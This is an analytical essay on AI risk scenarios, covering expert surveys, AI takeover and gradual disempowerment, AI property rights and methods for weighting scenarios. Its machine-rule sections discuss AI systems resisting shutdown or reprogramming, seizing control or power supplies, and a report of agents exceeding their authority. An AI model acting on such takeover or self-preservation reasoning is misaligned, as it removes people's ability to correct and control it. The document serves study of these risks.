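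The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are old. In April and May 2023 its organisers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group still put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

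A newer survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two levels that AI might reach by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If AI is only a capable assistant | If AI matches or surpasses the best humans |
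|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This question comes closest to the definition of a mass die-off used here. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause such a disaster by 2050, meaning an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models two days after the survey closed, which is some sign that governments will act.

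The research group AI Impacts has asked a much larger sample a looser question. In its first survey, in 2016, it asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. In 2023 the group asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was again 5%, but Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

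AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers had answered it in December 2024. They gave a median of 10% and an average of 18.3% in response to a question similar to the one asked in 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, adds that only 10% of those invited responded and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The main question did not specify a date.

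People often misquote this survey. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view is about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covers a permanent loss of power, so a respondent who expected machines to rule over a healthy population could also have answered 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes similar headlines about the 5% figure in the 2023 survey. No one can tell from these answers how much of the 10% concerns mass death.

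Other answers suggest that researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 70% were seriously concerned that dangerous groups would get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, while 11% named malicious use, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent with the 10%, because someone can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry.

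Some prominent researchers give higher figures for a shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. His caution applies to all these figures, because they are judgements about something that has never happened.

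### From a partial die-off to extinction

If 99% of humanity died, about 80 million people would still be alive, roughly the population of Germany. Extinction would therefore require something that kept killing the survivors, wherever they were, or made the whole planet uninhabitable.

A superintelligence that wanted everyone dead could kill most people or all of them. The other paths would probably leave survivors. An epidemic slows when the remaining people are immune or isolated, and some places far from the targets could still grow food after a nuclear war. Exterminism leaves at least the owners alive. But deaths could continue long after the first disaster, because cities depend on electricity, medicine and food that skilled workers produce and deliver. The survivors might also be too weak to resist a dictator or an AI system that took over later.

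### Why the survivors might not become better off

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that plagues are among the few forces that have substantially reduced inequality. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, but left the fields, buildings and tools intact. Landowners had to compete for the remaining workers, so wages rose and rents fell. Over the following century, the real wages of unskilled workers roughly doubled in much of western Europe.

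Landowners resisted, and workers gained only where they were both scarce and free to bargain. England passed laws in 1349 and 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but employers who needed workers paid more anyway. In parts of eastern Europe, lords were strong enough to bind peasants to the land, and the shortage of workers eventually led to harsher serfdom.

Machines that could replace the dead would remove the scarcity. The earlier examples of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines replace people, can show the effect. Start with one unit of capital, one unit of labour and a wage of 0.5, then suppose that a third of the workers die and all the capital survives:

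| Elasticity of substitution | Wage | Return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (machines replace people poorly) | 0.5 → 0.72 | 0.5 → 0.32 | 50% → 60% |
| 2 (easily) | 0.5 → 0.56 | 0.5 → 0.45 | 50% → 45% |
| Infinite (perfectly) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 50% → 40% |

The first row resembles the Black Death, except that land then played the role that machines play here. Workers earn 44% more and owners earn 36% less. In the last row, survivors get no raise because an employer who loses a worker can use a machine instead. The owners' return does not fall either, so their share of income rises. If the owners in the second row quickly built 50% more machines, the wage would rise further, to about 0.63, but labour's share would fall to 40%.

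Inheritance would also help less. Many survivors of the plague inherited land or goods from relatives, but people who owned no machines could not leave any to their heirs. But if a war destroyed the power stations and chip factories along with the people, human work would become necessary again. Its share of income might rise, though there would be far less income to share than before.

Measured inequality might also fall because poor people died. Suppose ninety people earn 1 each and ten people earn 91 each, so the richest tenth receive 91% of all income. If the ninety die and the ten keep their incomes, everyone left earns the same. A measure that counts only the living would show perfect equality, so a fair comparison has to include the people who died.

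## Machine rule: AI systems hold the final say

Under machine rule, most people survive but cannot take back the final say from AI systems. This could come about without a war or a clear starting date, so planners need some way to tell whether it has happened.

### The reversal test

People can delegate a great deal to machines and stay in charge, as long as they can still reverse major decisions that most of them object to. In a democracy today they usually can, if slowly. When a central bank sets interest rates that nearly everyone hates, parliament can rewrite the bank's mandate or replace its governors. Giving the job to an AI system would not change this as long as parliament could still overrule the system.

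Machine rule depends on what people can do in practice, whatever the law allows. Suppose AI systems have run a country's power grid for thirty years. Parliament has the legal right to switch them off, but no living engineer knows how to run the grid, and hospitals would soon lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If the country could train new engineers within ten years, it would have a serious problem but would not yet be under machine rule. It would be under machine rule if the AI systems controlled the training and refused to provide it.

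A human dictator backed by AI could also ignore the majority, so failing the test means machine rule only if no person or group could reverse the decision. Nobody might ever object, because AI systems shape what people read and whom they trust. Applying the test then requires working out what would happen if people did object, which is hard to observe.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a related "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so at once or because it already controlled too much of the government and the economy. He gives even odds that this point would come within ten years of AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. An AI with that much power might still obey every instruction, so people would keep passing the reversal test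 until it stopped obeying.

### Seizure and handover

In a seizure, AI systems with goals of their own take control against people's wishes. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) why current law might encourage this. Companies own the AI systems they build, and a company will want to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would expect this and have a reason to resist.

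An AI system needs more than a reason to resist in order to take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. A system that might fail has to weigh a takeover attempt against what it could get by cooperating, since failure would probably mean deletion. Alexander also hopes that AI will help prevent a takeover. Millions of copies of a system no smarter than the best human researchers could work out how to give later systems safe goals, but they would have to do the work honestly and arrive before any AI that could take over.

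People might also give up control on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and soon produce and buy most goods. Humans become a minority of voters and have little political power even when they vote together. This could happen very quickly if AI systems can be copied. If a million AI systems could vote in the United States and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the roughly 245 million eligible human voters within eight months. Salib and Goldstein, who favour some rights for AI systems, oppose a right to reproduce for a similar reason.

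A law that gave AI systems only economic rights would be a smaller step. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents. Its reply to the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment is that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. That is true, but whoever receives those returns can use them to buy political influence.

A handover by treaty is less familiar and perhaps more plausible. Two nuclear powers that feared each other's AI could let a jointly built system enforce limits on both. If either government could switch it off, the other would have little reason to trust the system, so they might make the arrangement irreversible. Guive Assadi discusses such "treaty bots" in *The case for AI property rights* as a way for AI systems to make agreements with each other, and warns that one side could secretly build in a back door.

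### How people could drift out of control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control by drift, without a rebellion or a law, through many small choices that each make sense to whoever makes them. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: all three need human work and thought to function. Nobody knows how they would behave without that need, because they have always had it.

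In the economy, the process starts with competition between firms. Managers who check every decision lose business to rivals who let AI systems choose suppliers and investments. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but few such requirements apply when they use machines. Young people stop training for professions they expect machines to take over, so firms come to depend on machines even sooner.

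As wages fall, people also lose influence as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so most production now follows what households want. If AI-run firms did most of the buying, production would follow their needs instead. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may still get richer while their share of economic power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

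Culture has so far depended on people to remember ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and spread most ideas, an idea could spread even if it harmed people. An early, harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. People may also turn to AI systems for friendship, news and advice because these systems are patient and always available. The systems would then partly shape what people want, including whether they want to take back control.

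The state depends on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. As with the resource curse, a government that got its revenue and its soldiers from AI would have less reason to look after its citizens. AI surveillance could also stop protests before they began. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may need AI to understand those laws. Elections could still continue. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people vote but their representatives ratify whatever the algorithms recommend.

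Losing human influence in one system weakens it in the others. AI companies that dominate the economy can pay for lobbying and advertising, which makes governments less willing to restrain them and the public less inclined to demand it. The guaranteed payments of redistributive socialism are a sensible way to let people buy what they need, but they can backfire by leaving people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. That scenario could therefore lead to machine rule unless citizens have some other leverage over the state.

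Drift could also begin long before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in these teams let the assistants' judgement replace their own, and the teams still outcompete others, successful work will reflect human values less and less.

### Could people notice in time?

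If AI systems give good advice, people could ask them how to keep control. An honest AI adviser might warn a government that it was about to lose its last engineers who could run the power grid by hand. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* goes further, claiming that "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the whole problem.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could each do what their users ask while society moved away from what people want. The users will often be companies that want profits or governments that want to stay in power. A government's AI adviser might see that citizens were losing influence and still refuse to help them force a change, because its job is to serve the government.

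This reply shows that ordinary people could lose control, but not that machines would gain it. If the AI systems stayed corrigible, whoever gave the instructions could still reverse a decision, and the result would be an oligarchy or a dictatorship. Machine rule would follow only if the people at the top also gave up their power to intervene. Competition might push them to do so if armies whose generals approved every move kept losing to armies without that check.

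People would also have time to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes, bans or unrest that stopped companies from building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, and suggest measures such as mandatory human approval of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. But each measure would cost money, so companies would try to evade it, and countries that rejected it might gain an advantage.

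There is little evidence for drift. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and the criticism is fair. The resource curse is the best historical example, but it is weak evidence on whether people would lose their bargaining power permanently, because even oil states need human soldiers and officials, who can change sides.

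### Life under three kinds of ruler

The reversal test says nothing about whether life would be good. That would depend largely on what the rulers wanted.

| Rulers | What people receive | What protects them | What could change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Plenty, on terms the rulers set | The rulers' goals | The goals could shift, or stay fixed while people's values changed |
| Indifferent | Whatever they can own or earn, or whatever the rulers do not need | Their usefulness, and the trouble of removing them | The rulers could find a use for the land and energy that people live on |
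| Hostile | Enough to serve the rulers' purpose | That purpose, or rivalry among the rulers | The purpose could end, and a mass die-off could follow |

Benevolent rulers could cure diseases, end poverty and leave people free to run their own lives in most respects, but nobody could correct the rulers' mistakes. One example in the discussion under Matthew Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* is an AI that serves a billionaire. After the billionaire dies, the AI might keep pursuing what it thinks its owner would have wanted and resist attempts to change it. A whole society could similarly end up living by the values of the people who trained its rulers a century earlier. If people in 1826 had built such a system, it might still be enforcing their views on slavery and women.

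Under indifferent rulers, people would live in whatever space the machines left them. Keeping humanity alive might take only a tiny part of a rich economy's output, but people need a lot of room. Farming takes up almost half of the world's habitable land. Rulers who wanted that land for solar panels could feed people another way, but they would have to make the effort.

Hostile rulers that wanted people dead would cause a mass die-off, which is a separate future, so hostile rulers in this one must have some reason to keep people alive. They might want workers where robots were scarce, or hostages to use against a rival AI. They might also treat people as a security risk, with constant surveillance and strict limits on where people could go and what they could learn. This is the worst of the three cases and probably the least likely, since it requires AI systems that care about people enough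 to keep them alive but not enough to treat them well.

### Living as property owners among richer machines

Barnett thinks that people could do well without controlling the world. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people keep their property and legal rights while their share of wealth and influence shrinks to very little. He compares people in the peaceful case to the landowning aristocrats who lost their dominance during the industrial revolution. Many of those aristocrats stayed rich, and some made new fortunes by investing in industry. Barnett also argues that AI systems with sophisticated minds could deserve freedom for their own sake.

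Suppose people own everything at the start, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while the world's total wealth grows by 18%. After fifty years they are 11 times as rich as before, but they own only 0.3% of the total. This would become machine rule if AI systems owned the other 99.7% and could use it to control politics.

A commenter on Barnett's post doubts that AI systems would become so rich. The people who overtook the aristocrats earned wages, but AI systems would probably earn no more than the cost of running them unless the law intervened. Humans start with all the wealth, and those who owned the computers might keep it. That would be continuation, with ordinary people at the mercy of other humans.

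Salib and Goldstein think trade could keep the peace between humans and AI systems. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. They illustrate the idea with a game whose payoffs are invented. If the two sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. Contracts add the option of repeated small trades that each give both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

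The result depends on how patient each side is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which counts later gains for less, and claim that including it would usually only mean more trades are needed. But discounted gains add up to a finite sum, which may never reach 5,000. With these payoffs, endless trade beats a successful attack only if each side values the next trade at more than 99.94% of the current one. If they trade daily, each side needs to value next year at a little over 80% of this year, which is easy. If they trade monthly, the figure is over 99%.

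People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is possible even if AI systems are better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. The argument fails if the system is short of energy, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

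In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explains that his case for property, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, does not require AI systems to want human workers. He thinks AI systems would respect human property to keep their own property safe. The other 49 US states could easily take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, but every state would then wonder whether it was next. AI systems that robbed humans would have the same worry about each other. Assadi accepts that this protection would fail if one system were so far ahead that it needed no partners, if AI systems could coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settled on a rule that protected only AI property.

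Such a rule would be simple and easy to check, which makes it a serious threat. Assadi answers that AI systems will probably join human organisations gradually, so future conflicts would be between mixed groups rather than between humans and machines. But history is only partly reassuring. The United States made treaties with the Cherokee, encouraged them to take up modern farming, and then drove them from their land in the 1830s, even though Assadi considers this a costly mistake for the United States.

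The weaker side's property lasts only while the stronger side gains from respecting it. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. But if the AI systems would win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1%, they could expect 98% from fighting, and would keep the peace only if humans had less than 2%. That share might still buy a good life in a very rich economy, but it would shrink as the machines grew stronger.

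### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

To rule, AI systems would have to work for long periods without help. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5, both released in 2025. By May 2026 the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length. A change to METR's method in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%, but the increase between models is far larger.

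Drift becomes more likely as AI systems complete longer tasks, because managers can leave more work unchecked. The ability to complete longer tasks is not evidence that AI systems want power, or that people could not take the work back. A system that fails half of its two-day tasks is also far from able to run a country.

A second precondition, at least for a sudden takeover, is that AI can improve AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, supervised by people, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these numbers, so the 26% figure needs outside confirmation. The increase shows how quickly a company can hand over important work to AI, but the company still sets the goals and could take the work back if it accepted somewhat slower progress.

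OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had repeatedly exceeded their authority, and both companies paused some of their work in response. These incidents show that instructions do not reliably restrain agents. But people could still stop the agents, so the incidents are not evidence of lasting machine rule.

The fastest route to machine rule would be self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Assadi describes a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows down if it is below one. Based on historical data, Assadi thinks r in AI is about equally likely to have been above or below one. But computing power and training data were also growing in those years, and a sudden software explosion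 would have to happen without new chips and produce all its own data. In a version of his essay last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%.

Later evidence also suggests that no such explosion had begun. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That pace was fast but steady. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September, but Help Net Security reported that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

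None of this rules out acceleration in 2027 or later. Anthropic's 26% figure dates only from August, too recent to have much affected the models that Epoch measured. Slow progress would protect people mainly against seizure, by giving them more chances to discover a dangerous system before it could win. It would help less against drift, which can take decades and requires only that machines become good enough for people to keep choosing them.

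## Assigning probabilities to the scenarios

A government that took all four scenarios seriously would have to divide its budget among them. It might train engineers to run a power grid by hand in case of machine rule, and buy shares in AI companies in case of redistributive socialism. The value of each measure depends partly on the probability assigned to its scenario, called the scenario's weight. Because the four scenarios cover every possible future and do not overlap, their weights must add up to one. Planners disagree about how to choose weights, and some refuse to use them.

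### The case for leaving probabilities out

In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios. He warned that people would be tempted to take only the most probable scenario seriously, which would return them to planning for a single forecast, the habit scenarios were meant to prevent. He also thought it made no sense to compare the probability of an event in one scenario with that of an event in another, because the two happen in very different worlds.

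His second objection is valid for single events but not for whole scenarios. Exactly one of the four labels will fit the world at any given date, so it is reasonable to ask how probable each is.

The first objection is more serious, but leaving out the numbers does not remove the judgement behind them. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only under machine rule. A government that wants the best average result should pay for it only if the probability of machine rule is above 5%. Officials who accept or reject the precaution are in effect judging whether the probability is that high, and nobody can challenge their estimate if it isn't written down.

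### Equal weights

Dator gives his four generic futures equal weights in the long run and rejects the idea of a "most likely scenario". This is a sensible rule in a workshop. His exercise is meant to challenge the assumption that the future will be like the present, and participants who had just heard that continued growth was 70% likely would put little effort into the other three futures. He also asks each group to discuss how probable its own future is, so participants are free to disagree with him.

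Equal weights are much harder to defend as a claim about the world, because they depend on how planners divide up the futures. Continuation includes worlds where AI stalls and worlds where it advances. If planners count these as two scenarios, each of the five scenarios gets 20% instead of 25%. They could also give equal weights to the sorting test's eight possible sets of answers. Half of those count as a mass die-off, which would then get 50%.

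| What gets an equal weight | Continuation | Redistributive socialism | Mass die-off | Machine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four scenarios | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Five scenarios, with continuation split in two | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The eight sets of answers | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |

A mass die-off gets a weight of 20% in one row and 50% in another, although the world is the same in both. Dator's practice has the same problem. His space class had two versions of growth, so weighting all five scenarios equally would have raised growth from 25% to 40%. He could reply that the two versions share growth's 25%, but then he would need a reason to count types instead of versions. We give each face of a die the same probability because the faces are physically alike, but there is no similar likeness between an economy that keeps growing and the death of a tenth of humanity.

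### Explicit weights that can change

In the October 2024 lecture *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) gave only a vague probability, "more than 10%", to each of his three scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within three to five years.

Giving each of the three scenarios a probability of more than 10% is enough to show that a finance ministry should not ignore any of them, but not enough to compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit, since any one scenario could have a probability anywhere from just over 10% to just under 80%. Korinek also lists "harbingers of AGI", such as automated scientific breakthroughs and a growing share of investment going to AI, which could lead someone to revise these probabilities. But a person could raise the fastest scenario from 15% to 60% and still truthfully say "more than 10%", so giving only the lower bound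 hides most revisions.

Exact probabilities are easier to criticise because others can check whether they add up to one, ask for the reasons behind them, and see how they change when the evidence does. But people may estimate them badly, and writing scenarios can make their estimates worse.

### Why detailed stories seem probable

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group gave an average estimate (geometric mean) of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations.

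An invasion and a suspension of relations together cannot be more probable than a suspension of relations alone, because relations are suspended in every world where both happen. Judging the combination more probable is a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the story easier to believe because it gives a reason for the suspension, but every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

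Scenarios about AI are full of such details. A short scenario might be that by 2060 people have lost the final say to AI systems. In a longer version, after a crisis over chip exports, two governments let a jointly built AI enforce a treaty, each becomes afraid to switch it off, and by 2060 people have lost the final say. The longer version sounds more convincing because it explains how the loss happens. But if it has four steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The story can still help identify what might go wrong, but the probability should be assigned to machine rule as a whole, which includes every other way it could happen.

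A related error is to give a possibility more probability when it is broken into parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave them 58%. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. When the researchers divided unnatural causes as well, the total for all causes was 126%. Psychologists call this unpacking. Naming a cause reminds people of it, and they do not take enough probability away from the others.

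Planners who describe four futures in detail can easily give them probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose they give continuation 0.5, redistributive socialism 0.4, mass die-off 0.4 and machine rule 0.3, for a total of 1.6. Dividing each number by 1.6 corrects the total and gives 0.31, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.19, but any scenario that gained from a longer or more vivid description keeps its advantage.

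### Do scenarios make people better forecasters?

Philip Tetlock tested this in experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One set concerned Quebec's possible secession from Canada, and another the future of Japan. Participants gave probabilities for the possible outcomes and worked through detailed accounts of how each might come about. Working through these accounts raised their probabilities for many of the outcomes, including incompatible ones, and the totals rose well above one.

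Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenarios misled them more. They could easily imagine how almost anything could happen, so they gave too much probability to too many futures. Their forecasts became less accurate, partly because the dramatic changes they imagined mostly did not happen. Hedgehogs, who might have benefited from considering more possibilities, changed their minds less.

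Scenarios did better in a later trial, which was part of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training, then scored their forecasts on questions about world politics. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more.

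The results are less contradictory than they look. The scenario training in the tournament warned people against the two mistakes Tetlock had found, which were predicting too much change and letting probabilities add up to more than one. Scenarios therefore seem to improve forecasts when people also check that their probabilities add up correctly, and to worsen them otherwise. This is fairly good evidence about political events within about a year, but weak evidence about AI in 2060, where there are no similar past events to start from. Neither study measured whether scenarios improve decisions, which is the main purpose of using them.

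### A probability tree for the four scenarios

A tree forces the numbers to add up. Planners start with one question, divide all the probability between its answers, and then divide each answer's share at the next question. The following numbers are invented, and only the method matters:

1. AI systems gain a final say that people cannot take back with probability 0.2.
2. If that happens, a mass die-off follows half the time. This gives 0.10 to a mass die-off and leaves 0.10 for machine rule.
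3. If people or human rulers keep control (0.8), a mass die-off still happens with probability 0.05, through war or an engineered disease, for example. This adds 0.04 to the mass die-off and leaves 0.76.
4. Of that 0.76, redistributive socialism gets 0.4 and continuation gets the remaining 0.6.

This tree asks about control before deaths, while the sorting test asks about deaths first. The labels come out the same, because any path that includes a mass die-off counts as one. The middle column gives the result, and the last shows what happens if the chance of losing control rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and nothing else changes:

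| | Loss of control 0.2 | Loss of control 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.456 | 0.285 |
| Redistributive socialism | 0.304 | 0.190 |
| Mass die-off | 0.140 | 0.275 |
| Machine rule | 0.100 | 0.250 |

One changed answer turns continuation from the clear favourite into one of four scenarios with fairly similar weights. If p is the probability of losing control, the weights are:

- continuation: 0.57 × (1 − p)
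- redistributive socialism: 0.38 × (1 − p)
- mass die-off: 0.05 + 0.45p
- machine rule: 0.5p

Each ten-point increase in p adds 4.5 percentage points to the probability of a mass die-off and 5 to that of machine rule. A mass die-off becomes more probable than continuation when p passes about 0.51. The ratio of continuation to redistributive socialism stays at three to two, because losing control does not affect what people would do if they kept it.

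The probabilities also depend on the second step, the share of losses of control that would be deadly. With p at 0.2, a share of one-tenth gives 0.06 for a mass die-off and 0.18 for machine rule, while a share of nine-tenths gives 0.22 and 0.02. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put the share higher still. The AI Impacts surveys are little help here because their main question does not separate deadly losses of control from others.

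Unlike vivid stories, trees can make a disaster seem less likely than it is. If a sceptic breaks a disaster into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance, the product is only 11%, mostly because the list is long. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems had seized power against everyone's wishes, we should be much less confident than we are today that they would leave people alone. The list may also omit other routes to the same disaster. A tree with three or four questions, each broad enough to include several routes, reduces both problems.

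### When a share of votes became a probability

Even a well-built tree gives bad results if its probabilities come from answers to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it has surveyed since June 2025. The panel includes scientists, economists, policy specialists, people from AI companies and superforecasters. Early on, the institute asked them about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, using scenarios much like those in its later survey of economists.

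The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. It originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. (The economists in the later survey gave rapid progress 14%.) But the experts had forecast what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI's progress. That is a share of votes, which isn't enough to work out the probability that a scenario will win. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the votes may be 90% sure of winning.

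The critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with first noticing the mistake and separates three questions that the institute had confused:

- How probable is rapid progress?
- How probable is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% probability. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens, and 20% of the time, by mistake, if it does not. She should then give a 36% probability that the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), which is higher than her 23% probability of rapid progress itself.

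Conversely, with the same error rates, an expert who answered 23% to the second question would believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely. The third question is harder still, because the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If four-fifths of the panel would say "rapid" after rapid progress and one-fifth otherwise, our expert should answer about 34% under a rule that penalises squared errors and 20% under one that penalises absolute errors.

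Hardly anyone would do this arithmetic during a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder of the task at the end. At least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering, so the 23% is hard to interpret even when it is labelled correctly.

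The institute corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), to state that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question's design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, so a direct question about progress could never be scored, while the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about other people's answers is useful when a respondent is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still forecast the others' answers well. He also pointed out that the white paper's main findings rested on several kinds of evidence and did not depend on this question.

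Forecasts of the panel's vote can be scored, which is a good reason to ask for them, but other questions are worth asking too. titotal suggests also asking each expert for their own probability, and then how the panel would vote if progress really were rapid. The answers would show whether an expert doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts that the panel would recognize it.

A commenter on titotal's post objected separately that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. There was no slower option, so the list may have led people to think of fast progress as normal. One of the white paper's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both reactions suggest that respondents were imagining rather different worlds for the same scenario.

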